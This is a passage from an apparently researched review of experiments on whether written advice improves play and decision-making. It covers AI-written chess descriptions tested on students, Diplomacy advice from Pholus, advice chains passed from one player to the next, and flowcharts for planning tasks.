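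o3's unrevised text for this puzzle is 80 words long. It recommends capturing with the king, gives Black's answers to three replies by White and concludes, "In every line Black has neutralised the attack", although it covers only those three lines. When Cui and colleagues gave o3 a tree with five replies, its new description also covered two more checks, one by a rook and one by the queen. Black can answer both by recapturing, so the omission would not hurt a good player, but it might confuse a beginner who trusted "every line".

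The text also calls the captured rook a knight. The revised version corrects this but puts one of Black's rooks on the wrong square.

The tree grows much faster than the prose as the writer includes more replies. For a puzzle with two moves by the reader, going from one reply to five expands the tree from three moves to 11. The prose only roughly doubled in length, because o3 cut less important narration. For a puzzle with three moves by the reader, the tree would grow from five moves to 61. With six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read at once. Readers did about equally well with either format as the number of replies increased, although in longer puzzles o3 sometimes dropped whole branches from its prose.

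Even the 80-word version is long for what it has to convey. It tells the reader what to do in four positions. Specifying four moves, each from 35 options, takes about 21 bits, while the text takes about 3,800 at eight bits per character. Most of the words explain why the moves are good, name pieces the reader can already see, or offer encouragement.

### Thirty students

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, by grandmaster Murray Chandler. Each student solved ten puzzles unaided, ten with the book's solution on screen and ten with a description by o3. The assignment rotated, so every puzzle appeared in all three conditions. Unlike in the main experiment, scoring stopped at the first wrong move on the worst branch, and the same rule applied when o3 solved the puzzles for comparison.

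The optimum was 0.722. Twenty-five students reported a Chess.com rating, so the three rating groups average only about eight people each. The last two columns show the gap closed.

| Reader | Replies tested | Unaided | Book's text | o3's text | Gap closed, book | Gap closed, o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 33% | 27% |
| Rated up to 800 | Three | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 | 30% | 17% |
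| Rated 801–1300 | Three | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 38% | 35% |
| Rated 1301–2000 | Three | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 | 41% | 17% |
| o3 | Three | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 60% | 69% |
| All students | Main line | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 45% | 56% |
| Rated up to 800 | Main line | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 37% | 46% |
| Rated 801–1300 | Main line | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 | 48% | 69% |
| Rated 1301–2000 | Main line | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 | 61% | 58% |
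| o3 | Main line | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 | 69% | 100% |

Both kinds of text helped every group. But when the opponent could vary its replies, the students closed only about a third of the gap, even with the answer on the screen. Unaided, o3 did slightly worse than the average student, yet it gained more than twice as much as the students from its own descriptions. Experiments that use language models as readers may therefore greatly overstate how much a text would help people.

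The students seem to have done better with the book's text when the opponent could vary its moves, and with o3's when it kept to the main line. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's descriptions capture the main line well but convey the alternatives less well. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Scores varied between students by about 0.12 to 0.13, so with 30 students the standard error of the difference between two conditions is roughly 0.03 (treating the conditions as independent). Scores with the two texts differ by 0.018 on three replies and 0.031 on the main line, and either difference could easily be chance. The improvement over no text is more than two standard errors in every case.

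The book's clear advantage is that it uses fewer words. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen and wins it back with a fork. The book explains this in 21 words and covers only the reply in which Black takes the queen. The language model's version covers two more replies in about 70 words, but it calls a black knight a pawn. One of the students noticed similar mistakes in the descriptions, and Cui and colleagues warn that such mistakes can confuse readers into choosing the wrong move.

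### Why a good score says little about general skill

All these texts are situational advice. A chess game often lasts 40 moves or more, so a player would need a new description every two or three moves, and someone with a strong engine would have to write each one during the game. A player who closed 90% of the gap with these descriptions might still be a beginner without them.

The students would have to be tested on new puzzles without any text to find out whether they learned anything general, as in the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. Cui and colleagues' data can't answer the question indirectly. Even if one group attempted its unaided puzzles after reading 20 descriptions, no other group attempted the same puzzles unaided, so a good score might just mean that the puzzles were easy.

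The keywords were the least useful part of the advice, even though they are the part most likely to apply to other positions, since forks occur in so many of them. General chess advice could still be useful. These keywords were only labels, and the word "fork" presumably gave neither model new information. A sentence on how to spot a fork might have helped more.

### Choosing between two annotated moves

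General ideas look more useful in an easier task. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, MATE, from about a million positions. Each position comes with two reasonable moves, and the reader has to pick the one Stockfish rates clearly higher.

A strategic note describes how a move affects one of five things: material, piece activity, pawn structure, space or king safety. Chess experts, including world champion-level players, wrote the rules that decide which of these matters most in a position. A tactical note gives a short sequence of likely moves from Stockfish and describes where it leads. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models saw no worked examples. Only the last model was trained on the dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

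| Reader | No notes | Strategy | Tactics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| o1-mini | 51.5 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| o1-preview | 56.4 | 65.4 | 77.2 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on the dataset | 63.5 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Strategic notes closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score for o1-preview, the best model not trained on the dataset, and tactical notes closed 48%. Most models gained more from a few concrete moves than from a description of the moves' purpose, which fits the results for chess puzzles. The comparison is inexact because each condition used a different set of 1,000 positions, though Wang and colleagues found the sets similarly difficult.

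The Llama model gained most from the notes, but it had trained on notes of the same kind. The notes use about 20 standard phrasings for each of the five strategic ideas, so the model may have learned which phrases tend to accompany the better move and relied on the annotators' habits as well as the chess.

These notes are also situational. Picking one of two moves is far easier than finding a good move among 35, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would require complete games.

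### How well language models play chess now

The models in these experiments were weak players. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including o3, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs and is rated about 1600 on the website Lichess. Some lost to a program that picked legal moves at random, mainly because they failed to give a legal move themselves.

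Language models have since improved considerably. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) matched ten models available in February 2026 against one another, with 40 games for each pair. Gemini 3 Pro finished 316 Elo points above o3, which corresponds to an expected score of about 86% in games between them. The models played about equally well in the opening, and the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game. Weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on. This suggests that written advice on openings, a favourite subject of chess books, would address the part of the game these models already play best.

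*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives more recent figures, on the Lichess scale. The last two columns of the table show how often each model avoided mistakes in 1,000 tactical puzzles, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%.

| Model | Lichess rating | First move sound | Whole line sound |
|---|---|---|---|
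| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% |

By the Elo formula, GPT-5.6-Sol would score about 94% against an opponent rated 1600, and Gemini-3.1-Pro about 97%. Each rating is based on only 32 games and could easily be off by 60 points or more, but the improvement since 2025 is far larger than that. These models are now as good as strong club players, though still below the median grandmaster on Lichess, who is rated 2730. Engines are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 in April 2026, though on a different scale.

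A reader as strong as Gemini-3.1-Pro would probably start well above o3's 0.622 on the puzzles in Cui and colleagues' study, which leaves less room for a description to improve its score. But about a third of the lines the best models predict in tactical puzzles still contain a mistake, so a writer without an engine would often give bad advice.

Queen is the first model in the table because Bhaskar and colleagues built it to both play and explain. It connects a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. During training, Queen explains the positions that follow its three most promising moves, and another language model combines these explanations into one for the current position. Queen then trains on the combined explanation. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

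Queen still plays worse than Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of putting an expert's knowledge into language, which they call "verbalization debt". Queen plays better than GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but its explanations scored lowest of the three for accurate use of chess ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. It may have favoured its own style, but it also rated Gemini-3.1-Pro above Queen, at 3.30. Nobody has yet tested whether people play better after reading any of these explanations.

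### Advice during a game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A player wins by controlling more than half of the map's supply centres. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Pholus, an adviser based on Cicero, a program that plays the game and negotiates in ordinary language. Pholus shows a human player the moves Cicero would make and the messages it would send, and updates them whenever the player sends a message.

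The study covered 12 games with 41 human players. Some were veterans, and others were novices who had never played and did not know the rules. Two to five people took part in each game, and Cicero played the remaining countries. On every turn, Pholus gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random. It offered about 3,700 sets of moves and 4,300 messages, or more than seven pieces of advice for each turn a person played. Advice this frequent is very different from a single page read before the game.

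Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while veterans accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even a player who does not follow it. That may be true, but the acceptance rates understate how much of the advice players used. Many wrote their own version of a suggested message, and a novice who rejected a set of moves could still copy some of them.

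To estimate how advice affected results, Gu and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts how many supply centres a player gains on a turn. Advice on both moves and messages had the largest positive effect, and advice on moves alone had a small one. Having no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, equivalent to losing one centre every 20 turns. Advice on messages alone seems to have made results worse, perhaps because a message that suits Cicero's plans may not suit the player's. Several players complained of this mismatch.

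In the fitted model, novices with advice were about as strong as the veterans they played against. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, although three or four of the seven players in a game usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

Five games is a small sample. If each game had one novice and every player had an even chance of surviving, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at most one novice was eliminated across all five. The study also had no comparison group of novices who played a whole game without help. The result is still encouraging for people who had just learned the rules, particularly in a game where Cicero won eight times out of 12.

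Gu and colleagues did not test whether novices kept any of this skill after the advice stopped. Their turn-by-turn comparison is poorly suited to the question because unaided turns came between advised ones. If novices had learned something lasting, they would have played better on the unaided turns too, making the advice look less valuable than it was. A novice who had gained territory with Pholus's help would also start the next turn in a stronger position, whether or not they had learned anything.

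On average, 80% of the moves the novices had in mind at the start of a turn matched the advice. This agreement fell by 10% by the end of the turn, after they had talked to other players, so they were evidently thinking about their moves rather than simply copying the advice. People who think about advice may remember more of it. A second game without Pholus would show whether these novices did, if they were compared with others who had played their first game unaided.

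## Messages from one player to the next: experiments with people

Pholus could offer new advice whenever a player's situation changed. Most people who write advice get one attempt and can draw only on what they learned in their own games. Psychologists reproduce this situation with *transmission chains*, in which each person plays a game and then leaves a message for the next player.

### Ten chains of eight players

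In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten video games, in which coloured blocks move around a grid. The instructions covered only the arrow keys and the space bar, so players had to discover what each colour did and how to win. They had two lives per game. Everyone except the first person in a chain read the previous player's message, which stayed on the screen during play. They could edit that message before passing it on, and part of their pay depended on how well the next player did.

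The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games. The total rose by 1.52 levels per generation (standard error 0.42), so on this trend the eighth players won about 30. Each game had four to six levels, so a perfect score would be between 40 and 60. The messages closed 27% to 53% of the gap between the first players' total and a perfect score. The number of key presses needed to win a level also fell by about four per generation.

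The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. About 80% of the changes were additions. Players who did well made more changes than players who did badly. This probably protected the chains, because someone who had failed to finish the first level often passed on a good message mostly unchanged. Tessler and colleagues saw several chains collapse for one generation and recover fully in the next. The chains might have lost much more if each player had written a message from scratch.

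A separate group played the games alone with unlimited lives. For each game, Tessler and colleagues compared the area under the learning curve for the chains with that for the solo players, and the correlation across games was 0.87. This shows that the same games were hard for both groups, but the correlation could be just as high if the chains had learned half as fast. In most games, the average chain and the average solo player reached the same highest level after roughly the same number of lives, which is better evidence that they learned at similar rates. Surprisingly little seems to have been lost between players, given that the eighth player in a chain had only a few sentences to represent 14 lives of other people's experience and had to start from the first level, whereas solo players resumed at the level they had reached.

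### Rules or strategy

In the game *Relational*, the player must remove all the blue blocks by pushing them into yellow ones, which may first have to be made from other colours. One chain's message was six sentences and almost 90 words long after four players had worked on it. The table gives a shortened version of each sentence.

| Sentence | What it conveys |
|---|---|
| You control the white block. | Fact about the game |
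| Push the blue blocks into the yellow blocks. | Goal |
| If there are no yellow blocks, make some by pushing red ones. | Fact about the game |
| Pushing other colours together also makes yellow blocks. | Fact about the game |
| You cannot move purple blocks. | Fact about the game |
| Don't push a block into a corner. | Danger, and the strategy for avoiding it |

A reader who already knew the rules would have learned something only from the last sentence, and might have worked that out too, since a player who can push but not pull can't get a block out of a corner. The standard used for tic-tac-toe and chess assumes that the reader already knows the rules, and by that standard most of this message isn't strategic advice.

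Tessler and colleagues' statistics seem to give strategy a larger share. The researchers used GPT-3 to sort all 3,994 sentences, and it was 78.5% accurate on sentences that people had already labelled. Most sentences were concrete facts or concrete actions, in about equal numbers, and both kinds predicted how well the next player did (coefficients of 0.78 and 0.87). More abstract strategy had a coefficient of 0.50, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.99. However, the concrete actions include "Avoid pink & orange blocks" and "Remove all blue squares to win", which mainly tell the reader what is deadly and what counts as winning. The statistical model also has no constant term, so the coefficients may partly reflect levels that players would have won without any message.

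A later experiment offers a better way to separate the two. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people each played five games of the same kind. A third had no advice, a third read a message from an earlier player, and a third read a message from a program. The program works out a game's rules by playing, then uses a language model to turn those rules into advice. Its messages therefore contain little strategy beyond what the rules imply, whereas people also wrote things like "take time to look for safe patterns".

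Messages from people raised players' scores by 0.12 and messages from the program raised them by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how far and how quickly players progressed. The difference could easily be due to chance. If strategic tips had been worth much in these games, the human messages should have helped more. But the program may have had better information about the rules than the people did, which could have made up for any strategy its messages left out.

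Colas and colleagues also gave a planning program the true rules from the start, and it solved most of the games in its first life. A reader who can plan that well needs no advice beyond the rules. The rules are also very compact. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10^20 possible sets of rules in the program's language, so specifying one takes at least 66 bits, about as many as eight characters of text.

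People plan less well, so strategic advice may help them more. The rules of *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes into holes, fit in a sentence, yet results varied widely from one generation of players to the next. Tessler and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to differences in the players' existing skill at video games. Giving everyone in a chain the full rules before they played would show how much the messages could add beyond the rules.

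### Combining advice with experience

A player who reads a message and then starts playing has two sources of evidence about the game. In Colas and colleagues' model, the probability of a set of rules T, given experience E and a message L, is

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

P(T) is higher for simpler rules. The program simulates the game to estimate P(E | T), the probability that rules T would have produced what the player has seen. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the rules were T would have written this message.

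Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-five chance that yellow blocks are deadly, and that a writer who believes they are is 20 times as likely to write "avoid yellow" as one who doesn't. Reading that advice moves the player's odds from 1:4 to 5:1, or about 83%. A single harmless collision with a yellow block would overturn this belief, but a player who follows the advice will never touch one. False warnings are therefore much harder to correct than false recommendations, which players soon test by following them.

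About 11% of the messages people wrote in the experiment contained errors. In one game, a player wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, and both the person and the program that received the message avoided the blocks completely for the first three episodes. Other players touched green blocks about five times in the same period.

Most advice was much more helpful, reducing the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. If one attempt is the best possible, the messages closed 58% of the gap between the unaided median and that best for people, and 83% for the program. True warnings reduced deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games. In games that depend on quick reactions, such as *aliens* and *missileCommand*, advice barely helped people, who needed practice with the keys.

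Messages that helped people more also tended to help the program more, but only weakly (correlations of 0.16 to 0.24). A message's value to a program is therefore a poor guide to its value to a person. The same was true of the chess descriptions.

Colas and colleagues also ran chains of programs with two lives each. Results improved over the generations in every game that the first program had not already mastered, with occasional setbacks in two. In one of those two, *plaqueAttack*, a player can survive either by shooting the attackers or by repairing the damage they do. A message described only one of these methods. Although that method works, later players could do worse if they took it to be the only one.

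### Telling and showing

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, measured what is lost when one person condenses what they have seen into messages another can use, as the players in these chains did. A teacher looked at 50 pictures of imaginary creatures, each labelled as belonging to a species or not. Membership followed a rule such as "has purple petals or thorns". The teacher then explained to a student in an online chat how to recognise the species, and both sorted 50 new creatures. Just over a hundred pairs took part.

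Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (interval 2.7 to 8.2), and teaching by chat took 57 seconds less on average than studying the pictures. Part of the time saved comes from the experiment's design, because teachers had to click on every picture even if they had already guessed the rule. But it makes sense that words would be quicker. The creatures had at most seven features, each present or absent, so there are only 84 rules of the form "this feature or that one", and specifying one takes about six and a half bits.

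Students also inherited their teachers' mistakes. Chopra and colleagues found that students disagreed with their own teacher on an average of 11.1 of the 50 new creatures, and with a different teacher of the same rule on 13.5. Problems arose when teachers didn't use the obvious word. One described a species of wingless bugs as "like a worm", which fits how they look but leaves the student to guess that the rule is about wings.

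About half of the relevant messages were general statements, some with a word such as "all" or "most" and some without, as in "they have saber teeth". Teachers seldom described individual creatures, although they could have. Of the 2,763 messages about the species, 1,751 came in the discussion after the teacher's unprompted explanation. A student who could not reply, like someone reading written advice, would probably have done worse.

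Words have a bigger advantage over examples when the rule is complicated. Sumers and colleagues extended their game with coloured shapes to rules at three levels of complexity, measured by the number of features in the shortest statement of the rule. "Triangles are good" has one feature, "Filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" has four, and the hardest rules had six. After ten rounds with a teacher who either wrote messages or demonstrated, each of the 208 learners judged all eight possible shapes.

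In the fitted model, learners who received messages had higher odds of judging a shape correctly than those who watched demonstrations. The odds were about 1.2 times as high with the simplest rules, 2.3 times with the intermediate rules and 3.6 times with the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer something simpler than the truth, as they had in the earlier robot game.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, also hid the objects' features from some teachers. This again made written teaching much less effective, and learners scored lower with it than with demonstrations even when the rule was simple. The demonstrations were no worse than before. Three-quarters of them achieved the highest possible score for the round, which a teacher can do without knowing how the learner sees the board.

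A demonstration may therefore be the better choice when the expert and the learner lack a common vocabulary, as AlphaZero and the grandmasters did. The learner then has to work out the rule, which learners found hard in Sumers and colleagues' intermediate task, even though teachers found demonstrating easy.

### When a little information is worse than none

In these experiments people could write as much as they liked. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, used a mathematical model to study what happens when messages have a fixed capacity. Each learner in a chain estimates how often three outcomes occur, with true frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%. A learner sees one outcome, combines it with the belief received from the previous learner, and passes the result on through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The model encodes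 beliefs using the best possible code for that number of bits, assuming every belief is equally likely to be sent.

Passing on every belief exactly would take about 13 bits, but chains with nine bits did almost as well after 20 generations. Between about five and nine bits, small increases in capacity made a large difference. Chains with less than six or seven bits did worse than a learner who had received no message, and chains with two or three bits did worse than chains with zero.

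Even a message with zero bits can do harm in this model, because the receiver treats it as evidence. A channel with no capacity delivers the same compromise every time, a fairly confident belief that the three outcomes are equally common, equivalent to having counted four of each. A learner who then sees the most common outcome once raises its estimated frequency to 5/13, or 38%. A learner who starts with a weaker belief, equivalent to a count of one each, raises it to 2/4, or 50%, which is closer to the true 70%.

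A person could avoid this by ignoring a message that seemed too vague to be useful, and Prystawski and colleagues expect that animals with poor communication mostly learn for themselves. The exact number of bits also depends on the task. But the result conflicts with the blackjack results, where the first rule or two brought the largest gain. They differ because a short blackjack rule is exact for the hands it covers and doesn't affect the player's other decisions, whereas a short message in this model distorts the receiver's whole belief. A writer with little space would therefore do better to state one thing precisely than to describe everything roughly.

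Prystawski and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such chain can learn. If there are V equally likely possibilities, the chain's final guess is wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1) / log2 V.

I is the smaller of two totals: the information the learners passed along, and the information about the right answer that came from the first learner's prior knowledge and everyone's observations. With 1,024 possible answers and I equal to 4 bits, for example, the chain fails at least half the time. Longer messages or more experience can help only if the learners have something new to report and the messages carry it.

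It also matters whose message the next player reads. In this model, learning from the more successful members of the previous generation partly made up for low capacity. In an earlier model by Prystawski and Arumugam, agents that solved a crafting task and passed on what they learned also benefited from choosing successful teachers and from abstraction. But the results suggested that choosing successful teachers can backfire in tasks that require exploration at first. This is probably because players who explore tend to score badly early on, so their discoveries are lost if everyone learns from whoever is ahead.

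### Advice against an opponent who reasons

Unlike the opponents in these video games, the second player in a *signalling game* thinks about what the first is trying to do. The first player knows something private and takes an action, and the second tries to infer from that action what the first knows.

Suppose a firm with low costs earns 10 at its normal output and 7 if it produces more, and loses 5 if a rival enters the market. If rivals take high output as a sign of low costs and stay away, the firm earns 7 by producing more, but only 5 at normal output because a rival enters. Playing strategically here means giving up some profit to influence what the rival believes. If rivals ignore output and enter anyway, producing more earns only 2, compared with 5 at normal output. "Produce more than you want to" is therefore good advice only against rivals who infer low costs from high output, and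 a reader may have trouble seeing why it is good advice at all.

Two-person teams are very good at such games. The usual standard for a team is the *truth-wins benchmark*, which assumes that if either member finds the solution, the team has it. If 40% of people would play strategically on their own, the benchmark for pairs is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Teams beat this benchmark in earlier experiments by the economists David Cooper and John Kagel. To find out why, Cooper and Kagel (2016), in *A failure to communicate*, let players receive advice from another player but not discuss it. These players could still draw on two people's insight, and the benchmark implies that anyone whose adviser had solved the problem should solve it too.

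Players whose advisers played strategically were more likely to do so themselves, but they still fell well short of the benchmark. Some advisers found the right strategy but did not pass it on, and some players received good advice but did not follow it.

These two losses compound. If 60% of the advisers who understand the game explain it, and 60% of the players who need the explanation act on it, the advice closes only 36% of the gap, even if every explanation is perfect. Better-written advice can raise only the second figure. A researcher who works out the strategy and gives it to people as a flowchart avoids the first loss, but still depends on readers to follow it.

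Conversation can reduce both losses. A partner can ask why anyone would give up profit on purpose, which may prompt an adviser to explain something that seemed too obvious to mention. A reader of one-way advice can't ask, and often can't tell a good adviser from a bad one. The video-game players may have trusted the messages they received more because they could check them quickly. Someone who reads that green blocks kill can see it happen, but a player who gives up profit in a signalling game may have to wait several rounds to find out whether rivals have understood.

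Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher have studied chains in which each player of an economic game advises a successor. Such advice is easier to follow when the game rewards two players for choosing the same option. If both have been told "choose left", each does well to follow the advice because the other probably will. One bit of information is then enough for the best possible result, even if it contains no insight into the game. The same bit is worthless to a player whose partner comes from a chain where everyone chooses right.

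## Decision aids for people: flowcharts and rules of thumb in trials

Falk Lieder's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen uses programs instead of a human adviser to find a good strategy and help describe it. Other researchers have tried short rules on decisions outside games, such as granting bail and running a small business, where nobody knows the best possible result.

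### Paying to look ahead

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, used a game in which the player guides a monkey up a tree along one of six paths. Each path has three steps, and each step has a hidden reward. Before moving, the player can uncover any of the rewards, losing one point each time. This penalty stands for the time and effort of thinking ahead. In one version, the first step gains or loses at most 4 points, the second at most 8, and the last gains or loses either 24 or 48. Many people neglect the last step, although it matters most.

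To find the best way to plan, Lieder's group treats planning as a game of its own. A situation in this game is what the player knows so far, b. A move, c, is either to uncover one more reward or to stop and take the most promising path. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, define the value of a move as

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)].

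E is the average over everything the player might find, and b′ is what the player knows afterwards. The term r is the fee, as a negative number, or, if the player stops, the expected reward of the chosen path. The maximum is over the possible next moves, c′. The calculation starts from situations with nothing left to uncover and works backwards.

Suppose the best final reward uncovered so far is 24. Uncovering another subtracts one point but has a one-in-four chance of showing 48, which would add 24 points, so the average gain is six points before the deduction. Once a 48 turns up, no other final reward can be higher, so the best strategy takes that path immediately, without looking at the steps on the way.

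### Cutting the strategy down to a flowchart

Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a program called AI-Interpret to shorten the full policy, which covers more than 16 million situations. They first recorded the best strategy's clicks in 64 games, then described each one with about 14,000 yes-or-no statements, such as whether the reward was on the highest level not yet uncovered. AI-Interpret clusters clicks with similar descriptions and looks for a short logical formula that fits the recommended clicks and excludes worse ones. It tests the formula in 100,000 simulated games. If the formula scores too far below the original strategy, the program drops the cluster that is hardest to describe and tries again.

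Dropping clusters resembles Shapiro's suggestion to leave rare exceptions out of endgame rules. The researchers then translated the formula into questions by hand and arranged them as a flowchart. In the version of the game described above, a player using the flowchart uncovers final rewards until a 48 appears, and then moves. Following it exactly would earn an average of 39.17 points, compared with 39.97 for the full policy.

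Skirzyński and colleagues tested flowcharts for three versions of the game, which differ in where the rewards vary most. The table gives average scores, based on the rewards each player had uncovered before moving. The last column shows how much of the gap the flowchart would have closed if everyone had followed it exactly.

| Rewards vary most | People without / with flowchart | Score without | Score with | Best strategy | Gap closed | Gap closed if followed exactly |
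|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 78 / 79 | 28.41 | 34.47 | 39.97 | 52% | 93% |
| At the first step | 70 / 76 | 22.75 | 24.02 | 30.14 | 17% | 77% |
| Equally at every step | 60 / 59 | 4.17 | 5.95 | 9.33 | 34% | 55% |

In the first version, shortening the strategy lost almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining gap came from people not following a very simple flowchart. Only 48% of people followed it in more than four-fifths of their clicks. In the third version, the flowchart itself missed 45% of the possible gain because the best strategy is much more complicated. The small gain in the second version could be chance. People already tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right approach when the first step varies most.

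These figures show how well people can follow a flowchart when they have a reason to. The flowchart groups were told to follow it and earned a bonus for doing so, while the other groups earned a bonus for their scores. People free to ignore the flowchart might have gained less.

A fourth experiment compared 214 people who had a flowchart with 226 who practised with feedback. After each game, players in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been on the best path, and had to wait if it hadn't. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. The flowchart group did clearly better in two versions, but there was no detectable difference in the third, where the first step varied most.

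This feedback is a weak comparison, though, because it was based on all the rewards, including those the player had sensibly left covered. Players could therefore be penalized for a good decision that turned out badly. Callaway and colleagues later found that people given this kind of feedback learned no more than people who only practiced.

### Steps in the right order

A flowchart of this kind is awkward to use because the reader has to think of a click and then go through the questions to see whether it is allowed. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) suspected that people would find it easier to be told what to do first and what to do next.

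The researchers compared the most complicated flowchart with two handwritten sentences describing the same strategy, giving each to 21 people. Agreement with the strategy was 85% with the sentences and 69% with the flowchart, and people took 21 seconds per game with the sentences instead of 32. Colours on the screen marked the places each instruction referred to, so people did not have to identify them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of format, and people would probably have done worse with both formats without this help.

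Becker and colleagues then automated the rewriting. Their program splits AI-Interpret's formula into separate conditions and checks the recorded games to find the order in which they apply. It looks for an event that marks the change from one step to the next, turns that event into an "until" clause, and removes details that make the recorded games harder to explain. A dictionary turns the result into words for a particular task. The dictionary still takes human work, and the group chose its wording by testing which version people followed most often.

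The two tasks in the final experiment were more realistic. In one, people planned a road trip and paid to look up hotel prices. In the other, they chose among three mortgages after looking at up to three interest rates. The last hotel and the last 25 years of the mortgage mattered most, so both tasks rewarded looking far ahead. The 37-word advice for the road trip told people to look up the most distant hotels first and stop once they had checked them all or found the lowest possible price.

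| Result | Without advice (54 people) | With advice (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mortgage chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Road-trip score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Agreement with the strategy, mortgages | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Agreement with the strategy, road trip | 27.9% | 49.8% |

The advice closed 64% of the gap to perfect performance, defined as choosing the cheapest mortgage every time. This is more impressive than the flowchart results because people could ignore the advice and earned their bonus for good decisions. But in the road trip task, agreement with the strategy reached only about 50%, even with the advice in red at the top of the screen.

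The advice stayed on screen throughout, so the results don't show whether anyone learned to plan. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed the advice without understanding why it worked.

### What people keep after practice

Callaway and colleagues tested learning directly by building a tutor that commented on every click during practice. If a click was worth less than the best one by the formula for Q, the player had to wait, and the tutor showed which clicks would have been better. People then played without help. In the table, choosing paths at random scores 0 and the best known strategy scores 100. The last column treats people who practised without feedback as the unaided readers.

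| Test after practice | People | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback | Gap closed by feedback on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 76% |
| Five-step game, immediately | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 40% |
| Five-step game, a day later | 248 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 56% |
| Road trip | 710 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 15% |

The skill lasted at least a day and carried over to a longer game with a different story. Much less of it carried over to the road trip, which looks different but can also be planned by starting at the end. Almost everyone trained by the tutor had learned to look at the final rewards first, yet they began with a final hotel in only 46% of the road trips. The researchers had already told them that the game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might help someone plan a road trip. A writer who knows what task the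 reader will face should therefore word the advice for that task and not rely on an analogy.

Another experiment, with 417 people, separated the tutor's explanations from its penalties. People who were only shown which clicks would have been better scored 71.8, slightly below the 75.8 of those who received no feedback. Those who received only penalties scored 77.7, and those who received both scored 87.5. Situational advice did not produce general skill by itself, even when it was correct and followed every mistake. The experiment did not test a written statement of the strategy, which might have been enough on its own.

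*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) cites earlier work from Lieder's group in which video demonstrations of the best clicks taught people as well as immediate feedback did.

People who learned from Callaway and colleagues' tutor also kept using its strategy in a new setting where it wasn't especially effective. They had apparently learned the strategy but not when to use it. Another sentence of advice, such as "Start at the end only if the last step varies most", might fix this, though readers would need to be able to tell which step varies most.

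### Weighted checklists

People using flowcharts and decision trees, including those for blackjack and chess endgames, answer one question at a time. With a checklist, they can instead add up points for several facts and compare the total with a threshold. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) describe a method for making such checklists, called select-regress-and-round, in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*.

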